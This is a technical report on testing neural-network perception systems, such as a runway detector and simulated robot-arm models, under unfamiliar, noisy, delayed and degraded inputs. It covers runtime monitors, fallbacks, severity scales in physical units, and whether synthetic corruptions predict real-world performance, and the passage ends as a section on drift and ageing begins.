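# Testing neural networks with unfamiliar, noisy and ageing inputs, and checking that their fallbacks work

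## The network, its monitor and its fallback

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour comes from examples instead of written rules. Engineers choose its structure, and a training procedure then adjusts its internal numbers until the program gives mostly right answers on a set of labelled examples. Cars, aircraft and robots use such networks mainly for perception, which means turning camera images and other sensor signals into usable facts, such as where the runway is. Engineers have no other workable method for some of these tasks.

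Nobody can check the network line by line against a specification, and good results on a set of test images may reveal little about kinds of images missing from that set. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues, 2026) points out that under DO-178C, the standard for software in commercial aircraft, testing can only be one part of the evidence because it cannot show that errors are absent. Engineers therefore usually put two more parts around the network (the "learned component"). A monitor accepts or rejects the network's output while the system runs. After a rejection, the system uses its fallback, which may be to stop, slow down, switch to a simpler controller or hand over to a person. Testers apply disturbances, meaning deliberate changes to the inputs, sensors, hardware or surroundings, and observe how all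 three parts behave together.

### One image on its way through the system

In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, for example, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) trained a small object detector, YOLOv5-n, to find the runway in pictures taken during an aircraft's landing approach. They used 6,410 synthetic training images of 22 runways, generated with Google Earth Studio. For each picture, the network returns a rectangle around the runway and a confidence score. In a complete landing system, other software would calculate the aircraft's position from the runway's place in the image.

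Two checks run before the network processes a picture from the aircraft's camera. The first compares the aircraft's position and attitude, measured by other sensors, with a "landing cone": 0.08 to 3 nautical miles from the runway, on a descent path between 2.2 and 3.8 degrees, at most 4 degrees off to either side, with limits on roll, pitch and yaw. The second computes the picture's brightness, saturation, entropy and amount of edges, and rejects the picture if any of these falls among the most extreme values found in training, for instance the outermost 1%. If the picture passes both checks, the network draws its rectangle. A third check then tests whether the numbers from the network's last internal layer lie inside "boxes" drawn around the numbers that correct detections produced during training.

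An output that passes all three checks goes to the position software. If it fails any of them, the fallback has to take over. Dario and colleagues' experiment ends when the output is rejected and includes no fallback. In a real aircraft, the crew might take control, or break off the approach and climb away.

Testers usually judge a predicted rectangle by its intersection over union, which is the area it shares with the true rectangle divided by the area the two cover together. Many applications accept 0.5, but Dario and colleagues required 0.7. If a distant runway is ten pixels wide and the predicted rectangle is the right size but three pixels too far to the left, the intersection over union is 7/13, or about 0.54, so the detection passes at 0.5 and fails at 0.7. Valentin and colleagues, whose network locates the runway's corners, say that on a typical approach, errors of more than two pixels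 can shift the estimated position of the aircraft by hundreds of metres, mostly along the direction of flight. A tester using the 0.5 threshold would therefore record some dangerous outputs as correct.

### Three boundaries that do not coincide

Engineers write down in advance the conditions in which the system is meant to work, called its operational design domain (ODD). The runway detector's ODD is the landing cone, with an unobstructed view of a distinctively marked runway, in clear daylight without fog or rain.

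The training distribution is the statistical population from which the training data came. An input unlike that data is out-of-distribution (OOD), whether or not the network handles it correctly.

The model scope is the set of inputs on which one particular network is in fact correct. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, write it as

D_f = { x : f(x) = Ω(x) }

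where f(x) is the network's output for the input x and Ω(x) is the true answer. A perfect monitor would accept every input inside D_f and reject every other. Nobody can list the set beforehand, since that would take the true answer for every possible image, and a retrained network has a different scope and so needs a different perfect monitor.

The last two boundaries differ, because a network can classify an unfamiliar input correctly and a familiar one wrongly. Guérin and colleagues show this with ordinary photographs. They took a network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes, and brightened the test pictures step by step. The network still recognised one cat at the strongest setting, which made it misclassify most of the other pictures. It also labelled an unaltered frog a ship, although the picture came from the same collection as the training data.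 A monitor that looks only for unfamiliarity would reject the cat and accept the frog. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) notes that classifiers often get some of their training images wrong too. The runway detector likewise makes errors on about a fifth of its ordinary test images.

The brightening experiment also shows that "unfamiliar" is a vague term. Accuracy fell from 94% on the original pictures to 80% at double brightness, 55% at triple and 38% at quadruple, and the tester has to choose the point at which a picture counts as OOD. But whether the network was right is a matter of fact once someone has labelled the picture and, where the task needs one, settled on an error threshold. Guérin and colleagues therefore want testers to score monitors against the network's errors, which seems right. Unfamiliarity is still useful for deciding which inputs to try, since a monitor may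 catch errors from one cause and miss those from another.

The ODD and the training distribution can also differ. Dario and colleagues found that only 7,868 of the original 12,212 training images, about 64%, lay inside the landing cone, and they discarded the rest. If they had kept them, the training distribution would have included many images from conditions in which the network was never meant to operate.

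*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) sorts the gaps by cause, using the example of a traffic-sign detector for European cars. A Chinese sign lies outside the ODD. A rare European sign lies inside the ODD, but the training set may have too few pictures of it for the network to learn it. The network can also fail to learn a sign that the training set covers, because the developers tuned the training for the best overall score. All three gaps cause misread signs, but more pictures would help mainly with the rare sign.

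### When the same thing looks different, and when the thing is new

In a covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes while the relation between an input and its right label, p(y|x), stays the same. The runway looks different, but it is still a runway and still in the same place. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a network trained on daytime images that has to work at night. Fog, a blurred lens and a vibrating camera mount have similar effects.

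In a semantic shift, the content itself is new. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) gives the examples of an overturned truck and of people in winter coats in front of a pedestrian detector trained in summer. It uses a separate term, "novelty", for objects that belong to none of the network's classes, such as a dog crossing the road in front of a system with no label for dogs. Dario and colleagues count novelty as semantic shift too, and this report follows their wider usage because it is simpler. For the runway detector, an example would be a closed runway with large crosses painted on it.

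The difference between a degraded image and new content affects both the monitor and the fallback. A check on brightness and saturation can catch haze, but it would probably pass the closed runway, which may be as bright and colourful as any other. Filtering out noise or switching to a backup sensor may make a degraded image usable, but Ferreira and colleagues observe that neither helps when the content is new. If an object belongs to no known class, the network cannot classify it correctly, so a fallback that waits for a better answer from the same network will not get one.

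The distinction becomes unclear in extreme cases. If a tester brightens a photograph of a dog enough, a person can no longer tell that it shows a dog. If the tester keeps the original label, they are marking the network against an answer that the picture doesn't support.

### Where a monitor can look

Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), written for the British nuclear regulator, distinguishes three kinds of monitor. Environment monitors check the surroundings and inputs, health monitors check the network's internal state, and behaviour monitors check its outputs. The European aviation regulator's guidance has nearly the same three targets for monitoring.

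Checks on surroundings and inputs are simple. The landing-cone check is a handful of inequalities, which engineers can verify like any other software. But it covers only part of the written ODD. The runway images came with no record of the weather, so Dario and colleagues could not check for fog that way, and a foggy picture taken from a permitted position passes. Adelard considers this a general difficulty and says that deciding automatically whether an image meets a condition on lighting may be beyond current technology. It suggests narrowing the ODD to one that sensors can check, or changing the surroundings, for example by adding lamps. Input checks also run independently of the network, so they cannot take account of its particular weaknesses.

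Checks on the internal state go after those weaknesses directly. The "boxes" in the runway example are one such check. Valentin and colleagues built a more elaborate one, which breaks the network's internal numbers down into 512 recurring patterns. They classed a pattern as content if it behaved alike across four sources of images, and as style if it did not; content patterns tend to follow things like runway edges, style patterns things like haze and colour. Their monitor uses 34 of the patterns to judge whether the network has picked up enough of the runway. On an artificial test set it reached an AUROC of 0.96, meaning that it would rank a random bad image above a random good one 96% of the time. (They call the bad images "out-of-model-scope", but in a different sense from Guérin's. Theirs depends on missing internal evidence, and a network could lack that evidence and still hit on the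 right answer.)

All such checks have a weakness in that they depend on the network they check, so a disturbance that corrupts the network's internal numbers may also corrupt the monitor's evidence. Adelard warns in particular against reading a network's confidence value as a probability.

Output checks test whether a network's answer makes sense. For example, a runway that appears, vanishes and reappears in successive video frames is suspect. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) adapts a method from satellite navigation, in which a receiver compares redundant signals to find inconsistencies. The landing system checks whether the predicted points on the runway agree with one another geometrically, and rejects them if they do not. Output checks miss wrong answers that are plausible, such as a neat rectangle around a parallel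 taxiway. A second sensor can sometimes catch such an error, and Ferreira and colleagues describe monitors that compare a network's output with laser measurements or with a second camera. This works for tasks that involve shape and position, but helps little when the network only has to identify what kind of object the picture shows.

### Testing the parts and testing the whole

A component test runs the network on stored data, with or without its monitor, and compares the outputs with known answers. The runway experiment is a component test. Its ordinary test set has 2,212 images of 79 runways that were absent from training, and Dario and colleagues judged each image separately. Component tests are easy to run and repeat, but they do not cover anything that happens after the output.

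A system-level test runs the whole system, including the fallback, to see what happens to the aircraft or car. This is usually a closed-loop test, in which the system's outputs change what it senses next, for example in a simulator or on a track. If the network places the runway too far left, the aircraft steers left, and the next image comes from a position that no stored sequence contains. Errors can grow or cancel out as this repeats. *LARD 2.0* (2026), which presents a newer set of runway images, mentions landing studies that use closed-loop simulation.

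Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*, argue that roboticists should judge how well the whole robot copes with unfamiliar conditions, not just how well the learned model does. Two observations in the survey by Ferreira and colleagues support this. First, perception errors differ enormously in their consequences. A car that mistakes a tree for a street lamp may drive exactly as before, while one that misses a pedestrian may kill them. Second, component tests tend to be too optimistic. In one comparison, simulation exposed several safety violations that tests on stored data had missed. Testers still need component tests alongside whole-system tests, because component tests are the practical way to get through many thousands of images.

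For each run, a system-level test has to establish whether the network failed, whether the monitor detected the failure in time, and whether the fallback then reached a safe state. A simulator makes it easier to check the network because it records the runway's true position. The tester must still decide how large an error counts as a failure, which depends on the situation as well as the image.

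"In time" refers to the lead time, which is the time between the monitor's alarm and the moment when harm can no longer be avoided. At 140 knots, a typical approach speed for an airliner, an aircraft takes about 77 seconds to cover the three nautical miles from the far end of the landing cone, and about two seconds to cover the last 0.08 nautical miles. A monitor that raises its alarm five seconds after the network goes wrong is therefore useful at the far end but too late at the near end. A component test on single images would give it the same score in both places.

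The fallback needs a test even when the monitor works perfectly. Adelard holds that any monitor needs a recovery strategy, and expects this will usually mean handing over to a person, because if a conventional program could do the network's job, the network would be unnecessary.

### Four combinations

For any single input, the network is right or wrong and the monitor accepts or rejects.

| Network | Monitor | What follows | Share of all cases |
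|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Accepts | Normal operation | (no special name) |
| Right | Rejects | The fallback starts without need | Availability cost |
| Wrong | Rejects | The fallback starts when needed | Safety gain |
| Wrong | Accepts | The error passes into the system | Residual hazard |

The three names come from Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*. In the simple form used for the runway detector, each is a count divided by the total number of inputs. If a network is wrong on 100 of 1,000 images, and the monitor rejects 60 of those 100 along with 90 of the 900 it gets right, the safety gain is 0.06, the residual hazard 0.04 and the availability cost 0.09. Safety gain and residual hazard always add up to the network's error rate, here 0.10. Dividing the residual hazard by that rate gives the miss rate given failure, which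 is 0.4 here because the monitor lets through four failures in ten. A better network whose monitor had the same miss rate would have a smaller residual hazard, so residual hazard alone is a poor guide to how good the monitor is.

The names are also accurate only if the fallback works. Rejecting a wrong output is a gain only if the fallback is safer than using that output. Ferreira and colleagues note that it may not be safer to hand control to a human driver when the situation calls for a fast reaction, or to make an emergency stop on a motorway. With such a fallback, rejecting a correct output reduces availability and also puts the system in danger.

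## Choosing and producing unfamiliar and noisy inputs

A tester should list the disturbances before producing any of them, because a test set built from whatever is at hand will mostly contain disturbances that are easy to make. The list starts from two documents that the developers should already have: the operational design domain (ODD) and the hazard analysis, which records what could go wrong, how badly and in what circumstances.

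Each limit in the ODD gives at least two entries, one just inside it and one outside. The runway detector's ODD requires clear daylight without fog. Thin haze that still counts as clear is inside the limit, so the network has to find the runway through it. Fog is outside, but the tester still needs to know what happens in it because an aircraft can run into fog during an approach. The network passes an entry inside the limit if its output is correct, while the network and monitor together pass an entry outside it if no wrong output gets through.

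The hazard analysis shows which entries deserve the most test runs. Lohn (2020) explains in *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* that carmakers rate a hazard by how badly it could injure people, how often the situation arises and how easily someone can still control the vehicle. Dario and colleagues divide faults into interaction, development and physical faults, which can suggest further entries. Bad weather would be an interaction fault, a gap in the training data a development fault and a broken sensor a physical fault. They add that some faults have no counterpart in the input. A memory error in the computer that runs the network is probably one of these, so a list of only altered pictures is incomplete.

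Two recent robot studies instead introduce changes at several points from the sensors to the motors. Both test vision-language-action models, networks that turn camera pictures and a written instruction into movement commands. They use LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, such as putting a bowl on a plate. *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines 22 disturbances at five points: the pictures, the instruction, the arm's readings of its own position, the commands, and the surroundings. *LIBERO-RIG* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the tasks the same and changes 11 properties of the hardware, such as the camera's angle and the wear on the gripper's pads.

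Cui and colleagues also distinguish observable faults, which change the pictures directly, from latent ones, which do not. For example, if the controller makes every movement 20% too strong, the first picture is the same as usual. A monitor that checks only pictures cannot detect this fault until the arm has moved wrongly, so the list also needs some latent faults.

### Severity in physical units

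A severity scale should use a quantity that someone can measure outside the laboratory, such as visibility in metres, light level in lux or camera tilt in degrees. Nobody can compare a software setting such as "fog, severity 3" with a weather report or a limit in the ODD.

Meteorologists measure fog by the distance over which the air weakens a beam of light to 5% of its strength. If that distance is V, an object at distance d keeps roughly 0.05^(d/V) of its contrast. With V at 5 kilometres, the runway keeps about 4% of its contrast when seen from the far end of the landing cone, 3 nautical miles away, and about 92% from the near end, 0.08 nautical miles away. A filter that reduces contrast equally in both images would therefore simulate a different visibility in each.

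Cui and colleagues give most of their scales in such units. They turn the fixed camera by 2, 5, 10, 15 and 25 degrees, and make the gripper's pads between 5% and 25% too small or too large. They start with small changes because a scale that starts too high misses the point at which the network begins to fail. They do not claim that these steps match wear measured on real robots, and a tester with maintenance records could match it more closely.

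A severe disturbance can also make the task impossible, in which case a failure is not evidence about the network. To check for this, Cui and colleagues replayed human demonstrations under a fault that rotates every movement command, after correcting the commands for the rotation. The replays succeeded about as often as undisturbed ones, so a controller that knew about the fault could have done the tasks. For the camera faults, they checked whether the objects stayed in view, and found that in 5% of the runs a needed object never appeared. But in a set of runs where everything remained visible, one model's success rate still fell to 23% when the camera was moved, so the model was responsible for those failures.

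### Pass criteria before results

The tester should fix the pass criteria before seeing any results. Reasonable criteria can disagree, so a tester who chose between them afterwards could decide whether the model passes. Cui and colleagues report two criteria. Under the first, a model passes a severity level if it succeeds in at least 80% of runs. Under the second, its success rate must be at least 90% of its own undisturbed rate. One of their models, NORA, succeeds in 83.8% of undisturbed runs, so it needs only 75.4% to pass the second criterion. If a disturbance reduced its success rate to 78%, it would pass the second criterion but fail the first.

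The criterion must also state how to calculate the uncertainty. Cui and colleagues measured a success rate of 76.7% at the middle severity, over 168,000 runs. Treating every run as independent gives a 95% interval of 76.5% to 76.9%. But runs of the same task tend to succeed or fail together, and treating the task as the unit gives an interval of 74.2% to 78.9%, about twelve times wider. Similarly, the runway test set has 2,212 pictures of only 79 runways, so its error rate is probably less certain than it would be if the pictures were independent.

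### Families that the developers never see

Nobody can test a disturbance that nobody has thought of, so the nearest substitute is one that the tester knows about and the developers do not. The tester sorts known disturbances into families, such as noise, blur, weather and obstruction, and keeps several whole families away from everyone who trains the network or tunes the monitor. Holding back only some of the blurred pictures would still let the developers prepare for blur. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019), whose corrupted photographs became a standard test, likewise asks researchers not to train networks on those photographs.

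*Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (Mahato and Ren, 2026) shows how much a monitor's measured performance can depend on the family of distortions used to test it. Mahato and Ren ran OpenVLA, a robot model, on five LIBERO tasks, with 100 runs in each condition. Covering part of the picture with a black rectangle cut the number of successes from 57 to 17. They then fitted a simple monitor to the model's internal numbers to detect the moments shortly before a failure. The monitor reached an AUROC of 0.972 in failed runs with the rectangle. It reached only 0.689 (0.5 is chance) in failed runs with picture jitter, which was not used in the fitting, so a test with the rectangle alone would have missed this weakness.

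Even these figures need replicating, because Mahato and Ren fitted and scored the monitor on runs with the same starting positions. They also report no failures in 100 runs with shifted colours, which is hard to reconcile with 43 failures in undisturbed runs.

Training on one family of disturbances may not help with another, even a similar one. *LIBERO-RIG* tests OFT-Plus, a version of OpenVLA-OFT with extra training on the disturbances in an earlier benchmark, *LIBERO-Plus* (2025). The extra training raised the success rate from 70% to 87% when the scene camera was turned, and from 59% to 79% when it was moved. It did not help when the wrist camera was displaced, which the training had not covered, or when there were faults in calibration or timing. Cui and colleagues remark that a benchmark with only camera disturbances would have made OFT-Plus look robust.

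Holding a family back does not work if the training data already contains it. Many developers start from a network that someone else trained on huge collections of web pictures. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, searched one such collection and easily found pictures resembling the standard corruptions, including noise, blur and bad weather. So they designed six distortions that rarely occur on the web. One rebuilds a picture from small tiles of other pictures, and another breaks it into bent vertical lines. By a common measure of the distance between two picture collections, their set was about 70 from the web pictures, compared with about 40 for the standard corruptions.

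An aircraft camera will never produce a mosaic of small photographs, so these distortions show how a network handles novelty in general but reveal little about any particular hazard. A tester can use realistic families of distortions to cover the ODD and artificial ones to test beyond it. Once the developers have changed the system in response to results on a held-out family, that family no longer counts as held out, and the next version needs to be tested on a new one.

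### Image corruptions at graded severity

The cheapest way to produce disturbed inputs is to alter stored pictures with a program. Hendrycks and Dietterich applied 15 corruptions to test photographs from ImageNet, a collection in 1,000 classes. The corruptions cover noise, blur, weather and digital effects such as JPEG compression, each at five severities. To score a network f on a corruption c, they add its error rates E at the five severities and divide by the same sum for AlexNet, an older network:

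CE(f, c) = [E(f, c, 1) + … + E(f, c, 5)] / [E(AlexNet, c, 1) + … + E(AlexNet, c, 5)]

The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of the 15 values. Dividing by AlexNet's errors stops the hardest corruptions from dominating the average. ResNet-50, a later network, has an mCE of 76.7%, so it makes roughly a quarter fewer errors than AlexNet on corrupted pictures.

ResNet-50 also makes far fewer errors than AlexNet on clean pictures, 23.9% against 43.5%, so its better score on corrupted pictures may not mean that it is more robust. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore add a relative corruption error, which subtracts each network's clean error from its error at every severity. Suppose a network errs on 24% of clean pictures and on 45, 52, 60, 68 and 75% at the five severities, while AlexNet errs on 44% of clean pictures and on 60, 66, 72, 78 and 84%. The ordinary corruption error is 300/360,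 or 0.83, so the network looks better than AlexNet. The relative version is (300 − 120)/(360 − 220), or 1.29, because corruption raises the network's error more than AlexNet's. In Hendrycks and Dietterich's own results, relative robustness barely changed between AlexNet and the ResNet networks.

For a safety test, the result for each disturbance matters more than either average. UniVLA, one of the robot models Chen and colleagues tested, kept 58% to 65% of its undisturbed success under noise, changed brightness and camera shake, but only 2% under motion blur. An average over these disturbances would hide that the model almost always fails under motion blur.

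Programs that corrupt pictures suit large, repeatable comparisons, because each altered picture has an original with the same label. The results are misleading when the altered pictures differ from what a camera would record. These programs change the finished picture, after the camera has amplified, smoothed and compressed it, whereas most real disturbances act earlier. The file format can also alter the pictures. Hendrycks and Dietterich saved theirs as JPEGs, so the noisy ones also contain slight compression damage.

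### Noise from a real sensor

A camera pixel measures light by counting electrons. Light arrives in separate packets at random moments, so a pixel that collects N electrons on average will vary by about √N from one exposure to the next. This is shot noise. The electronics that read the pixel add read noise, which has the same size r however bright the pixel is. The two are independent, so their squares add:

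total noise = √(N + r²)

With a read noise of 5 electrons, a pixel that collects 100 electrons has a total noise of √(100 + 25), or about 11.2 electrons, and a signal-to-noise ratio of 8.9. A pixel that collects 10 electrons has a total noise of √(10 + 25), or about 5.9 electrons, and a signal-to-noise ratio of only 1.7.

Many tests instead add Gaussian noise of one fixed size to the whole picture. The table shows the result when the tester matches that size to the noise in the 100-electron pixel.

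| Electrons in the pixel | Real noise | Real signal-to-noise ratio | Ratio with fixed noise of 11.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100.1 | 99.9 | about 890 |
| 100 | 11.2 | 8.9 | 8.9 |
| 10 | 5.9 | 1.7 | 0.9 |

The fixed noise gives the bright pixel far too little noise and the dark one almost twice as much as it should have. If the tester had matched the noise to the dark pixel, the 100-electron pixel would have had just over half the noise it should. Constant Gaussian noise therefore misrepresents dark scenes, and the pixel used for calibration determines whether the test is too hard or too easy.

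To turn a daylight picture into a dark one, the tester converts the sensor's unprocessed values to electrons, divides them by the factor by which the light falls, draws a random count around each result, and adds the read noise. The tester then applies the camera's own amplification, rounding, colour processing and compression. The order matters because noise reduction and compression spread noise across neighbouring pixels. Noise added at the end has a fine grain that the real camera would never produce, and a network or monitor might react to that grain. This method also gives the severity scale a physical unit, since halving the light or the exposure time halves the number of electrons.

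The model leaves out faults such as permanently bright pixels and stripes, which the tester has to add separately. It also needs a well-lit original image, because a dark one already contains noise.

Noise can affect other sensors too, but the two robot studies contradict each other on its effect. Chen and colleagues added noise to the reported position of the robot's hand, and their seven models kept on average only 39% of their success rate without noise. Cui and colleagues ran a similar test and found no effect, with success rates of 93.1% with the noise and 93.2% without it. The studies overlap in noise level and in some of the models tested. Cui and colleagues confirmed that the noise reached the models' inputs, and concluded that the models rely on the pictures to locate the arm. When they added the noise to the controller's readings instead, one model's success rate fell from 96% to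 47% at 2 centimetres. Perhaps the studies connect the models to the simulator differently, but neither study explains the conflict. A tester should record where in the system the noise enters, and confirm that it reaches only the intended component.

### Frozen, missing and late data

A frozen camera keeps delivering its last picture. That picture may be sharp, bright and familiar, so a monitor that checks pictures one at a time will probably accept it. At 140 knots, an aircraft covers about 72 metres per second, so after a two-second freeze the network's answer would be correct for a position 144 metres behind the aircraft.

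The tester can freeze the picture with or without updating its time stamp. If the repeated picture keeps its old stamp, a simple check on the stamp will catch it. If the camera's electronics attach a fresh stamp, the picture will pass that check, and the monitor would have to detect that nothing moves. A lost signal may produce a black picture or no picture at all, and the software may handle these differently.

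Chen and colleagues tested related faults in the commands and position readings. When commands reached the arm one, three or five control steps late, the models kept 48% of their undisturbed success on average. When 5%, 10% or 20% of commands were lost, they kept 70%, and every model did better with lost commands than with late ones. This is probably because the arm pauses when a command is lost, whereas a late command moves it according to an outdated picture.

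Their test of missing position readings uses a flawed severity scale, which changes the kind of fault as well as its frequency. At the mildest level, the simulator repeats the previous reading 10% of the time. At the other two levels, it sends zeros instead, 50% and 100% of the time. Three of the seven models nearly always failed at the top level, but the test cannot separate the effect of the zeros from the effect of losing every reading.

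Timing faults can also cause unexpected failures. When Cui and colleagues ran the control loop at 5 cycles per second instead of the usual 20, success fell from 93% to 15%, although they had predicted in writing that changing the control rate would have little effect. At the normal rate, the arm completes only about 17% of each commanded movement before the next command arrives, so the models have learned to command larger movements than they need. At the slower rate, the arm completes about 64% and overshoots.

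### Real recordings, new objects and generated images

With recordings of rare conditions, testers don't need to check whether a program imitates fog correctly. The ACDC collection, for example, contains street scenes recorded in real fog, rain and snow, and at night. But someone has to find such conditions, drive or fly through them and label the results. In *Runtime Verification for Deep Learning Systems*, Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler and colleagues (2025) consider the cost often prohibitive, and doubt that any such collection would cover all the odd cases that a system meets in use. The sample can also be misleading, since crews may stay at home in the worst weather. Unless the crew measured visibility or light level at the time, nobody can place a picture on the severity scale.

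New objects and scenes test semantic shift, which blur and noise cannot imitate. The tester might paint crosses on a simulated runway or paste an animal into a road scene, but must first decide what the right response would be, because the network may have no label for the object. A pasted object may have sharp edges or no shadow, and a monitor could reject the picture because of these flaws and appear to have detected the new object. To check for this, the tester can paste in a familiar object in the same way and see whether the monitor rejects that picture too.

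Simulators, virtual globes and image-generating networks can produce complete scenes, including some too dangerous to stage, but their pictures may share small peculiarities that real photographs lack. *LARD 2.0* reduces this risk for runways by taking its pictures from several simulators and virtual globes, and by including airports with more than one runway. If a network fails only on pictures from one generator, the tester should suspect that the generator's peculiarities caused the failure.

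Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues point out that an image-generating network could cover everything that happens in use only if it accurately modelled all that variety, and building such a model would be as hard as training a network that never fails. They call generated test inputs a partial solution and note that other researchers dispute the value of such inputs. A generator may also alter the scene while changing the weather, for instance by moving the runway's edge slightly, which would make the stored label wrong. For runway corners, where errors of more than two pixels matter, a person would have to check the labels.

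### Searching for the mildest disturbance that causes failure

An automated search uses each result to choose the next test, whereas in the methods above the tester chooses the disturbances. Moghadam, Borg and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Testing in an ADAS Case Study*, searched for roads on which a simulated car would leave its lane. One of their methods, a genetic algorithm, starts with a set of roads and drives the car along each one. It favours the roads on which the car strays furthest from the middle of the lane, and combines and slightly alters them to make the next set. All their new search methods found failures within the time allowed.

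Their search looks for the largest departure from the lane. A safety tester usually learns more from the mildest disturbance that causes a failure, because mild disturbances tend to be more common and the result shows how much margin the system has. For a single severity scale, the tester can keep halving the interval between a pass and a failure. If the network finds the runway at 10 kilometres' visibility and misses it at 2, the next test is at 6, and seven such tests locate the limit to within about 60 metres. This works only if more fog never helps, which is not guaranteed, since some of the robot models in Chen and colleagues' tests did slightly better at a stronger setting. The tester should therefore start with a coarse scan of the whole scale, with several runs at each setting if the outcome varies.

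A search that combines several disturbances needs a common measure of mildness, such as how many degrees of camera tilt are as bad as losing a kilometre of visibility. Each disturbance can be expressed as a fraction of its ODD limit. If records exist, the measure can instead be the disturbance's probability, so that the search can find the most likely combination that causes a failure.

The results of a search do not give a failure rate. Hendrycks and Dietterich draw the underlying distinction in two formulas. Robustness to corruption is an average over corruptions c, weighted by how often they occur:

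E_c [ P( f(c(x)) = y ) ]

Robustness to an adversary is the worst case over all small changes δ up to some size b:

min over ‖δ‖ < b of P( f(x + δ) = y )

A search resembles the second formula. The fifty failures it finds may all be versions of the same bend, so Moghadam and colleagues also measured how much their failing roads differed. Some failures may come from errors in the simulator, so the tester should try to reproduce the important ones by other means.

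### How far current models fall

Cui and colleagues tested nine robot models in 881,500 runs. For the eight models tested on all four groups of tasks, the average success rate fell from 93.2% without disturbance to 91.4%, 84.5%, 76.7%, 59.1% and 50.9% at the five severity levels. Chen and colleagues tested seven models in 93,800 runs. The models' success rates were between 79% and 97% without disturbance, and between 40% and 63% with disturbance, averaged over all 22 disturbances and three severity levels. The table gives some of their settings and the share of the undisturbed success rate that the models kept on average.

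| Disturbance | Mild | Medium | Strong | Success kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the picture covered | 10% | 20% | 40% | 33% |
| Noise on the hand's reported position and angle | 1 cm, 5° | 3 cm, 10° | 5 cm, 15° | 39% |
| Motion blur | 5 pixels | 9 pixels | 15 pixels | 46% |
| Late commands | 1 step | 3 steps | 5 steps | 48% |
| Lost commands | 5% | 10% | 20% | 70% |
| Irrelevant objects on the scene | 1 | 3 | 5 | 78% |

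A model's success in undisturbed runs is a poor guide to its success under disturbance. Two of Chen and colleagues' models each succeeded in 95% of undisturbed runs, but in only 57% and 50% of runs under disturbance. In *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026), which compares six models, the most robust model had 85% success under disturbance but ranked below several others on undisturbed tasks. Changes to the camera and the robot lowered success the most, to averages of 58% and 60%, while the models performed well under changed lighting. Lighting changes may be easier to handle because, unlike camera movements, they leave every object in the same place in the picture.

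Performance also falls in different ways. Lohn argued in 2020 that image and speech networks get worse gradually as their inputs become less familiar, which would let a tester estimate results between two tested severities. Some recent results fit this. As blur increased, OpenVLA-OFT kept 61%, then 29%, then 2% of its success rate on undisturbed inputs. But when Chen and colleagues added a single irrelevant clause to the instruction, their mildest setting, two models kept less than 2%, while the other five kept 60% or more. Those two models start to fail somewhere below the mildest level tested, and the results cannot show where.

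All of these robots were simulated, and Chen and Cui and their colleagues applied only one disturbance in each run. A real robot may face more than one at once, such as a worn gripper and a dirty camera.

Li and colleagues used their artificial distortions to test 58 image classifiers and 19 people on the same task. Most of the networks did much worse than on the standard corruptions, and their scores varied far more from one network to another. The best networks equalled or beat the best people. A tester therefore cannot assume that a picture too distorted for a person is also too distorted for a network.

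### Do synthetic results carry over to real conditions?

In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) tested networks that label every pixel of a street scene as road, car, person and so on. The networks had been trained on Cityscapes, a collection of ordinary street pictures. The researchers tested them on the 15 standard synthetic corruptions at severity 3, and then on ACDC's pictures of real fog, rain, snow and night. Across the networks, the average synthetic score correlated with the real one at 0.759. The researchers conclude that synthetic corruptions are a reliable substitute for real ones, at least for comparing networks.

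The results for single conditions vary much more. Scores on synthetic snow had a correlation of 0.867 with scores on real snow, but the correlation was only 0.349 between synthetic and real fog, and 0.270 between changed brightness and night. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that the two scores have in common, which is 75% for snow, 12% for fog and 7% for night.

Some of this is easy to explain. The usual brightness corruption makes pictures brighter, whereas night makes them darker, and it doesn't reproduce the low signal-to-noise ratio of a dark scene. The usual fog corruption adds a random cloudy texture without regard to distance. Frost overlays predicted performance in real fog better than synthetic fog did, at 0.680, so a corruption's name is a poor guide to which real conditions it can stand in for.

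*SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) reports the same pattern, with a strong correlation for snow and weak ones for fog and brightness. It argues that even the weak correlations support using synthetic corruptions instead of collecting real pictures, because they are positive. That seems too generous, because a network that is good in general will tend to score well on both tests, producing a positive correlation even if the synthetic fog is nothing like real fog.

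Li and colleagues' work gives another reason for doubt. If a network's training data included blur and noise, a good score on blurred pictures may reflect that training rather than show how the network handles conditions absent from it. The Cityscapes networks were trained on less blur and noise, so the correlation of 0.759 may not hold for networks trained on web pictures.

Correlation also does not measure the gap between synthetic and real scores. If every network scored 30 points lower in real fog than in synthetic fog, the correlation would be perfect, but a tester who relied on the synthetic scores would badly underestimate the danger. Synthetic corruptions are good enough for choosing between candidate networks and finding weaknesses cheaply, but measuring the error rate in real fog requires pictures taken in it. The tester can record a small set of pictures in real fog of measured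 visibility, apply synthetic fog of the same visibility to clear pictures of the same places, and compare the network's error rates on the two sets. If the rates agree, the tester can use synthetic pictures for visibilities between those recorded.

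## Simulating drift and ageing

A blurred picture or a late command tests the system at a single moment, but machines and their surroundings also change over months and years. Drift is any gradual change in the inputs. One cause is ageing, the physical wear of sensors, mechanical parts or computing hardware.

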